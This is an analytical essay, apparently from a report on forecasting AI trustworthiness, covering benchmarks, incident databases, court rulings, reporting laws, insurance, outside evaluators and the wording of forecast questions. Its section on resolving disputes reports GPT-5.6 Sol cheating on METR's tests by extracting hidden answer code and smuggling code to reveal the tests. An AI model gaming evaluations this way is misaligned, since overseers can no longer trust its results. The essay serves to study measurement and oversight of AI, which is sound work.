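Code can pass every automated test and still create work for the people who maintain a project. It may be hard to read, or it may alter files unrelated to the problem. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) links to a finding that maintainers would reject many changes that pass SWE-bench's tests.

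The company Cognition built the FrontierCode benchmark to try to measure this difference. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 experienced maintainers wrote tasks and grading criteria based on their own projects, and spent over 40 hours on each task. The criteria cover correctness, tests, style and whether the change stays within its intended scope. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and stricter criteria in October, and scores fell.

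| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |

In November, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on the new version. The score is a weighted total over many criteria, and a solution gets zero if it fails any criterion that would block acceptance. Since no solution can score above 100%, at least 49% of Fable's solutions must have met all the blocking criteria. The true share could be much higher, because solutions can also lose points for lesser faults, so the score is not the share of its changes that maintainers would accept.

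The benchmark also doesn't measure how long a maintainer would need to repair a rejected change. A change with a single blocking fault might take two minutes to fix, while another might be quicker to rewrite from scratch. If Cognition asked maintainers to estimate repair times for a sample of solutions, the results would come much closer to measuring oversight burden. A forecast also has to name the benchmark version it uses, because Grok 4.7's score fell 19 points when the version changed, even though the model had not become any worse.

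### Better systems or less attentive people

The average number of human interventions in Anthropic's own Claude Code sessions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. An intervention usually requires both a problem and a person who notices it. If staff noticed 90% of problems throughout, then problems became 39% rarer. But the same fall could occur with no improvement in the agent if the share of problems that staff noticed dropped from 90% to 55%.

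Anthropic favors the first explanation because the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled over the same months. This is decent but inconclusive evidence against inattention as the main cause, because Claude judged which sessions had succeeded and could have overlooked the same subtle mistakes as the staff. Interventions are also an imprecise measure of mistakes caught. When Anthropic sorted why users interrupt Claude Code, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

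In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about the operators of industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why attention fades. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to watch for the machine's failures. Even a well-motivated person can't keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. The operator's skills also fade without practice, yet the operator is most likely to have to take over in unusual situations, which demand more skill. By this reasoning, each improvement in reliability makes the remaining failures harder for people to catch.

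People also tend to accept a machine's answer even when they are paying attention, which is known as automation bias. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested this with 27 radiologists, who classified 50 breast X-rays by how suspicious they looked. Each X-ray came with a suggestion supposedly made by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

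Some of those errors might have happened without any suggestion, and classifying an X-ray is different from reviewing an agent's code. Still, a similar effect would greatly change the break-even calculation. In the earlier example where a missed failure lost ten hours, delegation took 33 minutes when the checker caught 90% of failures. If the checker caught 46%, delegation would take about 80 minutes, longer than the hour the person would need to do the task alone.

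The number of interventions is much easier to interpret if a company also measures how attentive its reviewers are. It can plant known errors in the work they review, record how many they catch, and remove the rest before anyone relies on the work. If reviewers caught 180 of 200 planted errors in January and only 110 of 200 in June, a fall in interventions over those months would suggest that they were checking less carefully, rather than that the AI had improved. A second, independent check on a random sample of accepted work would also show how much reviewers miss, including kinds of error that nobody had thought to plant.

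### Counting failures in productivity estimates

Estimates of AI's economic effect have often assumed that it completes the tasks people give it. Anthropic (2026) added measures, including task success, to the January 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a regular report on how people use Claude. The measures drew on a million conversations and a million transcripts from business customers, all from November 2025. Success was lower on more complex work, and counting failures cut the company's forecast of extra annual growth in American labor productivity from about 1.8 percentage points to about 1, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*.

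A correction of this size shows how much a forecast can depend on reliability, even when the capability being forecast stays the same. The correction may still be too small if it leaves out the time spent on failed attempts. Suppose AI reduces an hour's task to 15 minutes of human work and succeeds two thirds of the time. The person saves 45 minutes on each success but loses 15 on each failure, because they then have to do the whole task by hand. The average saving is therefore 25 minutes, rather than the 30 given by multiplying 45 by the success rate, and it is lower still if some failures go unnoticed.

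However, a failed attempt can leave a useful draft, which would make the true saving larger. The size of the correction is also out of date, because the transcripts predate the release of Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models fail less often on the same tasks, but people are giving them harder ones.

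## Who answers for failures, and what records do they leave?

Employers need to know how much checking an AI agent needs and who pays for the mistakes that get through. Much of the information about who pays stays private. A shop whose chatbot misquotes a price, for example, may refund the customer the same day without anyone else learning about it. Forecasters can predict accountability only where it leaves a dated public record. Most existing records show that somebody noticed a failure, and far fewer show that anyone explained it, corrected it or paid for it.

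### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, is the best-known public list of AI failures. Its editors collect reports of events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, and file all reports of the same event under one number. They recorded 233 incidents for 2024 and about 215 for 2025, an estimate scaled up from part of the year. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, has run a similar monitor since 2023. Its software searches the news for incidents and for hazards, meaning events that could have led to harm.

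Both lists depend heavily on what journalists choose to cover. Daniel Atherton, an editor of the AI Incident Database, told TIME that all the reporting worldwide captures only a fraction of the harm people experience. The security blog RockCyber adds that harms outside the English-speaking world are underrepresented, and treats the count as a minimum. One person has compiled about half of the database's reports, so the count could fall sharply if that person took another job, without any change in AI.

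The total also mixes malfunctions with crimes. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to sort the database's entries by cause. The share due to weak capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021, while the share that people caused on purpose has risen. Systems that generate images, video or voices now account for about half of the entries. When a criminal clones a voice to defraud someone, the software has done what its user wanted, so the incident provides little evidence about reliability. The number of malfunctions can still rise while their share falls. If they dropped from 40% of entries to 25% while the total doubled, their number would rise by a quarter.

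In November 2025, participants in a forecasting hackathon projected that the database would record 6 to 11 times as many incidents a year by 2030. They fitted a Poisson regression to its entries from the 1990s to 2025. This is a standard model for counts in which the expected number grows by a constant percentage each year. They let the growth rate change in 2021, when entries began to rise quickly, and gave recent years more weight. Their simulations produced a 90% range of about 1,250 to 2,500 incidents in 2030.

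To reach that range from 215, incidents would have to grow by 42% to 63% every year for five years. Yet the estimate for 2025 is slightly below the count for 2024, though the two figures come from different versions of the database, so the fall may not be real. The modelers tested their method by predicting 2022 to 2024 from earlier data. It did much better than a simple average in 2024, when incidents surged, but not in every year. They used the errors from this test to set the width of their range, so the "90%" is based on only three years of outcomes. The model also treats incidents as independent, although one popular new image generator could cause dozens of them. The modelers acknowledge that they ignored future regulation and that growth would level off once nearly everyone used AI.

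Like the number of AI disasters, the number of recorded incidents depends on how much people use AI as well as how often it fails. It also depends on what share of the failures reaches the database. Here is an invented example:

| | 2025 | 2030 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses of AI | 10 billion | 200 billion | 20 times as many |
| Serious failures per million uses | 1 | 0.2 | down 80% |
| Serious failures | 10,000 | 40,000 | 4 times as many |
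| Share recorded | 2% | 3% | 1.5 times as high |
| Recorded incidents | 200 | 1,200 | 6 times as many |

Recorded incidents rise sixfold, in line with the low end of the projection, even though each use is five times safer. Four times as many people are still harmed, so a regulator planning for the number of victims and an employer choosing a product would draw different conclusions from the same table.

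The database is weakest on responsibility. An entry usually names the companies that built and used the system, but that doesn't show that they apologized, fixed the fault or compensated anyone.

### Courts

Court decisions show who had to answer for a failure. The largest collection of decisions about AI mistakes is a database by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris. It covers decisions in which someone relied on content that an AI system had made up, usually citations of nonexistent cases. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at an estimated 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. By 10 October 2026 the total had reached 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal technology vendor Vaquill.

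The list therefore grew by fewer than two decisions a day in 2025 and by more than five a day in 2026. Some of the 2026 additions may be older decisions that Charlotin found late, but these are unlikely to explain most of the threefold increase.

A case gets onto the list only after a tool invents something, the person filing it fails to check, and a court notices and writes about it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, in which legal research tools that look up real documents before answering still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Each of these three steps can change independently, so the number of cases could rise even if the tools improved, for example if twice as many people used them without checking. Judges who have read about invented citations are also more likely to look for them.

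Written decisions record only some of the failures. Stanford CIS, a law and technology center, analyzed the American cases but left out a lawyer whom judges had questioned in court about invented citations, because the court had not yet issued a written opinion. No one counts the filings that people draft with AI, so the database can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

Responsibility is unusually clear in these cases, though, because courts hold the person who signed the filing responsible, whichever tool produced the mistake. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the first prominent case, a New York judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm in 2023. The company that made the chatbot paid nothing. UNC Law Library describes a new state court rule that explicitly requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist.

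Businesses have also had to answer for their chatbots. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline refused to pay and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

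The ruling came from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. Such rulings are also hard to forecast from, because a company that expects to lose can settle first. If businesses began to routinely accept responsibility for their chatbots, they would refund customers early and the number of rulings might fall. A forecaster who treated each ruling as a sign of accountability would then mistake this progress for a decline.

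### Reports that the law requires

A legal duty to report failures can uncover cases that never reach a newspaper or a court. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) bases its case for incident reporting partly on normal accident theory, which holds that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in complex systems. Audits before release can't prevent all of these accidents, so authorities also need to learn about incidents after release.

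The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report a serious incident to national authorities within 15 days of learning about it. The deadline is 10 days if someone has died and two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include grave harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The company must then investigate and take corrective action.

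The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover, such as machinery. A forecaster who relied on the original timetable might have predicted hundreds of reports for 2027 and mistaken their absence for a good safety record. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

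California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, and must alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include deaths and injuries that result from theft of a model or loss of control over it, and cases where a model deceives its developer, outside a test, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

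These laws will produce very little data about ordinary failures. TIME points out that only the most serious or safety-critical incidents meet their thresholds, so a deleted customer database or an invented legal citation would usually not qualify. By contrast, the American order on self-driving cars at first covered even scraped bumpers. California also keeps the individual reports out of public records. From 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized annual summary, which could become the first official yearly count of reported incidents.

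That count will be hard to interpret because the numbers are small. If critical incidents averaged two a year, about one year in seven would still have none. A rise from one report to four could be chance, or companies could have become more willing to report. An anonymous total shows that developers met their duty to report to the state, but not which of them fixed the fault or whether any victim received money.

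### Insurance and contracts

Insurance policies and contracts set out in advance who will pay for a failure. American insurers have begun to limit what they cover. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the industry, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability insurance. A business whose insurer adds such a clause has to pay for that harm itself or buy separate cover.

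Some insurers sell separate cover for AI failures. Munich Re, a German insurer, has offered guarantees of AI performance since 2018. In 2025 the startup Armilla launched a policy through Lloyd's of London for businesses whose AI tools perform worse than expected. Such policies can spread at the same time as AI exclusions, because an insurer may want to remove an unpredictable risk from its ordinary policies and charge for it separately. The number of exclusions is therefore a poor measure of whether insurers consider AI safe.

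Insurance prices would be more informative. Suppose a company pays $30,000 a year to insure itself against up to $1 million of losses from AI mistakes, and the insurer expects to pay out 60% of that premium, or $18,000, in claims. If every claim were for the full amount, that would imply a 1.8% chance of a claim each year. If the premium halved the next year, the AI might have become more reliable, but the company might also have used it less, or a rival insurer might have offered a lower price. To separate these causes, forecasters would need data on premiums, claims and the amount of work covered, which insurers seldom publish.

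Developers accept liability for copyright infringement much more readily than liability for mistakes. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers, and pay any damages, if someone sued them for copyright infringement over the output of its Copilot assistants. OpenAI and Google made similar promises that autumn. But in the terms it introduced in December 2024 for consumers outside Europe, OpenAI limited its liability to $100 or the amount the customer had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. It also told users not to treat the output as their only source of truth.

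This difference has a reasonable justification. A developer chooses the training data and the filters, so it can estimate and reduce the risk of a copyright claim. The harm from a wrong answer depends on how the customer uses it. The same incorrect number might matter little in a pub quiz but make a bridge unsafe. Still, the customer often can't inspect the model, and a rule that makes the customer bear every such loss gives the developer little financial reason to prevent it.

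Published terms are dated, so anyone can compare this year's version with last year's. They probably understate how much responsibility developers accept, because large customers negotiate private contracts. They also record only what developers promise. To check whether developers keep those promises, a forecaster would need to know how many claims customers made and what share of them developers paid.

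### Outside assessors

Since 2023, AI companies have let outsiders test some of their models before or shortly after release. METR takes no payment for its assessments and lists them in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. The list contains 15 model evaluations, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR did 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three were of Chinese models whose developers had published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so METR didn't need permission. A count like this measures how often assessors got access, but not how much they could see or publish.

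Outside evaluators' right to publish has changed quickly. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the evaluation, as METR disclosed at the top (METR, 2026). In October, *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that Anthropic was giving a METR team "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

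| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration or team | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| What the company can withhold from publication | Sensitive information in categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence | Non-public information, and all results about internal-only models |
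| What assessors can reveal about the limits | Whether their findings depended on redacted material | How redactions affected their conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and the effect |

*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but that Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one of the sensitive categories. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms at length. OpenAI can't remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

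OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that assessors would have access like an employee's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access isn't comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits on access might leave Apollo unable to determine whether models can act against users.

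Transluce has promised to publish its requests and OpenAI's answers, which could show what share of requests a developer grants. This statistic would be useful but biased upward, because assessors who want another invitation may ask only for what they expect to get. The share would then be close to 100% however little they saw.

In early 2026, METR assessed risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and reported that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions (METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*). By November, METR had disclosed that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for a second assessment (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that these redactions made METR's work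 harder to check (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). The second assessment concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which competitors would like to know, so the increase in redactions doesn't prove that companies were becoming more secretive.

The public learned that METR and Anthropic disagreed. In August, Anthropic said in the public version of its risk report that AI was accelerating its research, but not yet by a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

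A company can let assessors in without changing anything, so how it responds to an unwelcome finding is a better test of accountability than whether it accepts scrutiny. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the safety of its models remains its own responsibility. Readers of its next risk report can check whether the company has revised its estimate, moved the threshold or added safeguards. Each of those would be a dated public act that a forecaster could have predicted.

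## What makes a question about trust resolvable?

By the time a forecast about AI falls due, the test it relies on may have changed, the publisher may have stopped collecting the data, or the judges may disagree about what the question meant. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions, meaning it cancelled them without an answer. Questions about trust probably have a higher risk of annulment, because few official statistics exist on how often AI agents fail, how much checking they need or who pays for their mistakes.

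### The clairvoyant test

Decision analysts check the wording of a question by imagining a clairvoyant who knows every future fact. The question passes if the clairvoyant could answer it without asking what the writer meant. "Will AI agents be trustworthy by 2028?" fails because the clairvoyant, even knowing every mistake that every agent will make, would still have to ask which agents count, which mistakes matter and how many are too many.

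More precise wording can fail too. Suppose the question is whether an agent will succeed at two-hour software tasks half of the time. The clairvoyant would ask whether that means succeeding every time on half of the tasks, or half of the time on each task. METR explains that real agents fall in between. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The clairvoyant would also ask who would take two hours, since METR times skilled people who are new to the project, and someone who knew the code might be much faster.

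A question can pass the test and still mislead people who read the forecasts, as LEAP's question about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress did. The Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, at first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. But the experts had forecast what share of panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of the world. After readers objected, the institute corrected the announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid".

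Two experts could both reasonably answer 23% but disagree about whether "rapid" can win. One might be certain that exactly 23% of the panel will choose it. With three options, 23% can't be the largest share, so this expert is sure that "rapid" will lose. The other might see a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will, which gives it a 23% chance of winning. Question writers could catch this kind of mistake by drafting the sentence they plan to publish before they collect any forecasts.

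LEAP's question about when a government would restrict an AI system had a clear rule, but it was narrower than many readers would expect. Only restrictions on a system's initial public release counted, so the Forecasting Research Institute excluded the American order of June 2026 that suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models already on the market. Some forecasters who expected a late date had argued that governments usually regulate a product's use rather than its release, and the June order fitted that argument well.

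The institute was right to apply its rule as written, since changing it afterwards would have been unfair to those forecasters. But anyone who used the question to judge whether governments would intervene would have missed an intervention that cut off users around the world. A second question about restrictions on "release or access" would have covered it.

### State the exposure

A failure count needs to be paired with a measure of use. Cruise's 50 crashes couldn't be converted to a crash rate without mileage, and AI incident counts have the same weakness.

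The kind of use matters as much as the amount. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% time horizons estimated from benchmarks with those OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. The benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough, because Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from a general capability index and the companies measured different work. But even a threefold gap would change the answer to many questions. "Failures per 1,000 tasks" is therefore too vague, and a question should specify the task and setting, as in "wrong refunds per 1,000 refund requests at a named airline".

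### Name the version of the instrument

A test can change while keeping the same name. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, its results use 484 of the benchmark's 500 problems, and Epoch AI significantly upgraded the software connecting models to the test in February 2026. Anyone who forecast the growth in Epoch AI's scores from 2025 to 2026 was therefore also forecasting the effect of that upgrade without knowing it.

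METR's time horizons have changed in a similar way. When METR enlarged its set of tasks, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 earlier models, partly because some were no longer available, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). In November it added much longer and more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. A question that mentions only "METR's time horizon" could therefore refer to any of at least three sets of tasks.

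Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, estimated the effect of the change from version 1.0 to 1.1 using seven systems that METR had measured on both. Costa fitted a line to the logarithms of their horizons. A slope of 1 would mean that the new version multiplied every horizon by the same factor, which would be easy to correct for. The slope was 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390). At that slope, if one system's horizon was ten times another's on the old version, it would be 16 times as long on the new one. Progress would also look faster, because a doubling time of 207 days on the old version would become about 172 days on the new one for the same models.

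This correction is based on only seven systems, too few to make it reliable. The slope's confidence interval almost reaches 1, and Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference from 1 would take about 31 shared systems. METR also found that its new estimates generally fell within the old ones' margins of error. But a question with a threshold depends on the published estimate, so even a change within the margin of error can turn a "no" into a "yes".

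The comparison is part of a wider audit by Costa, who had set out to forecast AI capabilities from the computing power used to train models. Costa collected public records on 62 systems up to 12 August 2026, but only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR horizon. Compute estimates were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, whose developers keep the weights private. None of the 35 open-weight systems had a METR horizon. Costa concluded that the forecast would need strong extra assumptions, and audited the measurements instead.

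Of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, 52 (73.2%) came from METR's time horizon program. These appear to be two horizons, at 50% and 80% success, for each of 26 systems. Counting each system once would lower METR's share only to about 58% (26 of 45). Any flaw in METR's tasks would therefore affect most of the audit's quantitative results.

The audit is one author's selection. Costa describes it as a sample rather than a census and lists four known omissions. Some of the data missing from it are public. METR's website, for instance, lists horizons for several open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, so their absence from the audit must come from Costa's choice of systems or suite version. The percentages could be very different in another sample. The finding about missing compute figures is more likely to hold up, because developers decide whether to publish them.

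### Choose a publisher likely to continue

Even a well-defined question about an AI system's failure rate cannot be settled unless someone publishes the figure. Bosse and colleagues had AI agents write and screen 1,499 forecasting questions, then paid an expert forecaster to settle a random 100. Three had to be annulled because data were missing. A government shutdown had interrupted one source, and for the other two questions, the allowed sources did not publish the figure.

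Those questions were all due to resolve within about three months. A publisher has far more time to close, lose funding or change its plans before a question about 2028 resolves. OpenAI dropped its persuasion risk category while the AI 2025 survey question that depended on it was still open, and California's disengagement reports gradually stopped covering the miles that mattered most.

METR warns that it can't promise complete coverage. In August 2026, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a published horizon. Asking for the horizon of a particular future model is therefore risky, because METR may never publish it. A question about the longest horizon METR has published by a certain date is safer, though the answer could be too low if METR skips the best model.

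### Decide in advance how to settle disputes

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much can depend on one scoring rule. The model cheated in more of its runs than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. METR (2026) calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

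| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

A question asking whether the model's horizon would exceed 24 hours would have resolved "no" under the usual rule and "yes" under the other two. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It believed, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

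The estimates differ so much partly because the test has few long tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* notes that only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer, so a few runs on those five can change the result a lot. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the informative long tasks.

METR's usual rule makes sense for an employer, who wants the work done properly. But it may understate what the model can do, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task without it. METR also believes the wording of instructions affects how often models cheat. A forecaster could avoid some of this difficulty by asking separately about the share of runs with detected cheating, which is closer to a measure of trustworthiness than the horizon is.

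Question writers also need a rule for later corrections. In March 2026, METR corrected a calculation mistake that had affected its published horizons. The rule could be to accept corrections for one month after the question closes and ignore any that come later.

Some disputes are about reasonable choices of method rather than mistakes. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts at METR's tasks raises the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. A published horizon of 20 hours would then become at least 25.6 hours, enough to cross a 24-hour threshold. The doubling time barely changed, so this choice could reverse the answer to a question about the horizon's length but would usually not change the answer to one about its growth rate.

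### Limit gaming by the party being measured

SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems from public projects, lost much of its value because models had seen some of the answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks. This required no deliberate cheating, because developers train models on public code.

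OpenAI also found faulty tests when it audited 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. It judged 59.4% of the problems seriously flawed. In one, the tests required a function with a specific name that the problem description never mentioned. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, its written reasoning included details from the software's release notes that helped it guess an unstated requirement.

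About 82 of the benchmark's problems, or 16%, are flawed. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%. The best score in 2025 fell short of the AI 2025 survey's median forecast of 88%, but a model that had never seen the answers may have been unable to reach 88%. Forecasters who marked themselves down for missing the result may have been penalizing themselves partly for the benchmark's flaws.

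OpenAI has stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommends SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of leaked answers. As a developer, OpenAI has an interest in which benchmarks people use, but Epoch AI also labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".

Companies can influence the published result of an evaluation as well as the score. METR (2026) disclosed that it drafted a summary of its findings on Claude Mythos 5.2, that Anthropic had the opportunity to edit the summary, and that METR approved the final text. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR reports that OpenAI's review changed none of METR's conclusions, but warns readers not to treat such an evaluation as robust formal oversight.

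A question that relies on an outside assessor should specify what happens if the company withholds the figure. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research is a useful model because it includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Counting a withheld figure as a "no" gives the company a reason to publish good results, but it would be unfair if the company had a legitimate secret to protect.

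Measures of oversight are particularly easy to game, because a developer can simply make an agent ask for help less often. Forecasters can guard against this by requiring both the number of requests and the rate of serious errors in the same work to fall.

### When judgment has to replace a number

Some important qualities have no automatic score. In its November update, METR asked AI models to design new evaluations and had its own researchers judge them. According to Newsroom America, the researchers found none of the designs useful. Resolving a forecast about such work requires someone's opinion, and there are three common ways to get one.

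An expert panel can examine the evidence directly but still miss many flaws, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems to select the 500 in the benchmark. In the later audit, at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 difficult problems and found flaws in 82 that had passed the first review. The later reviewers had an advantage because they knew which problems a strong model had repeatedly failed. Panelists will probably do better if they see actual disputed cases as well as the general rules.

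Forecasters can also predict what a panel will say, as in LEAP's scenario question, which can be resolved even if the truth may not be known for decades. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) list "intersubjective" measures, which compare people's judgments with one another, as one of five types of evidence for identifying skilled forecasters when outcomes are years away. But predicting a panel's answer correctly shows only that a forecaster understands the panel. If most panelists wrongly believe that agents have become dependable, the forecaster who predicts that mistake gets the best score.

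LEAP's panelists both forecast and vote, so they could in theory vote to make their own predictions come true. With 339 experts, one vote changes the result by only 0.3 percentage points. In a panel of five, it would change the result by 20 points, so a small panel should exclude anyone who has made a forecast.

AI judges are the cheapest option. Bosse and colleagues had three agents, all running Google's Gemini 3 Pro, resolve each of their 1,499 questions. They disagreed on 131 questions (about 9%), and Claude Opus 4.5 then gave a further opinion on those. An expert who checked 100 of the results found four errors: two wrong answers and two questions that should have been annulled. The true error rate could plausibly be between 1.6% and 9.8%.

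That is encouraging, but the questions were unusually clear. The researchers kept only about one in nine of their drafts, after other AI agents checked them for ambiguity and for whether an AI judge could settle them. A question about whether a company "took responsibility" for a failure would be much harder to resolve. The Gemini agents on their own would also have annulled none of the questions, because they tended to accept search results without checking whether the question allowed the source.

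Agreement between AI judges can also be falsely reassuring, because copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. Two of the Gemini agents had identical instructions and disagreed on 70 questions, while each disagreed with the differently instructed agent on 100 to 102. Using judges from different developers is safer. *Beyond Naïve Prompting* (2025) compared judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with the majority vote of human evaluators on 60 explanations of forecasts. Each judge agreed with the majority on 55 or 56. This is only indirect evidence about settling forecasts, because the judges assessed explanations rather than establishing what happened.

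A mixed system could save most of the work. The expert needed an average of 13 minutes per question, so checking all 1,499 would have taken about 325 hours, compared with about 28 hours for only the 131 disputed ones. The organizers should also check a random sample of the rest, because judges who all make the same mistake won't disagree.

### Rewriting "Will AI agents be trustworthy by 2028?"

"Trustworthy" covers too much for one question, so the writer has to choose a single property, such as whether agents take forbidden shortcuts. A question about shortcuts leaves out a great deal. An agent could obey every rule and still misread half of a company's invoices, and the answer would not show how much checking the agent needs or who bears the consequences of its errors.

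Next, the question needs an instrument and an exposure. Gray Swan's public tracker, with its 25 scenarios, can supply both. Outsiders can look up its results, but those results don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work, so a 2% cheating rate on the scenarios does not mean that an agent will cheat on two invoices in every 100. Developers could also train their models on similar scenarios, which might lower the rate on the tracker more than in real use.

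"AI agents" is also too broad, because cheating rates on the tracker differ widely between models. The question writer could ask about the best model from each of three large developers, but people may disagree about which model is best when a company sells several. Each company's most expensive model is easier to identify. A question limited to those three models would leave out all other developers and the cheaper models that may do much of the world's routine work.

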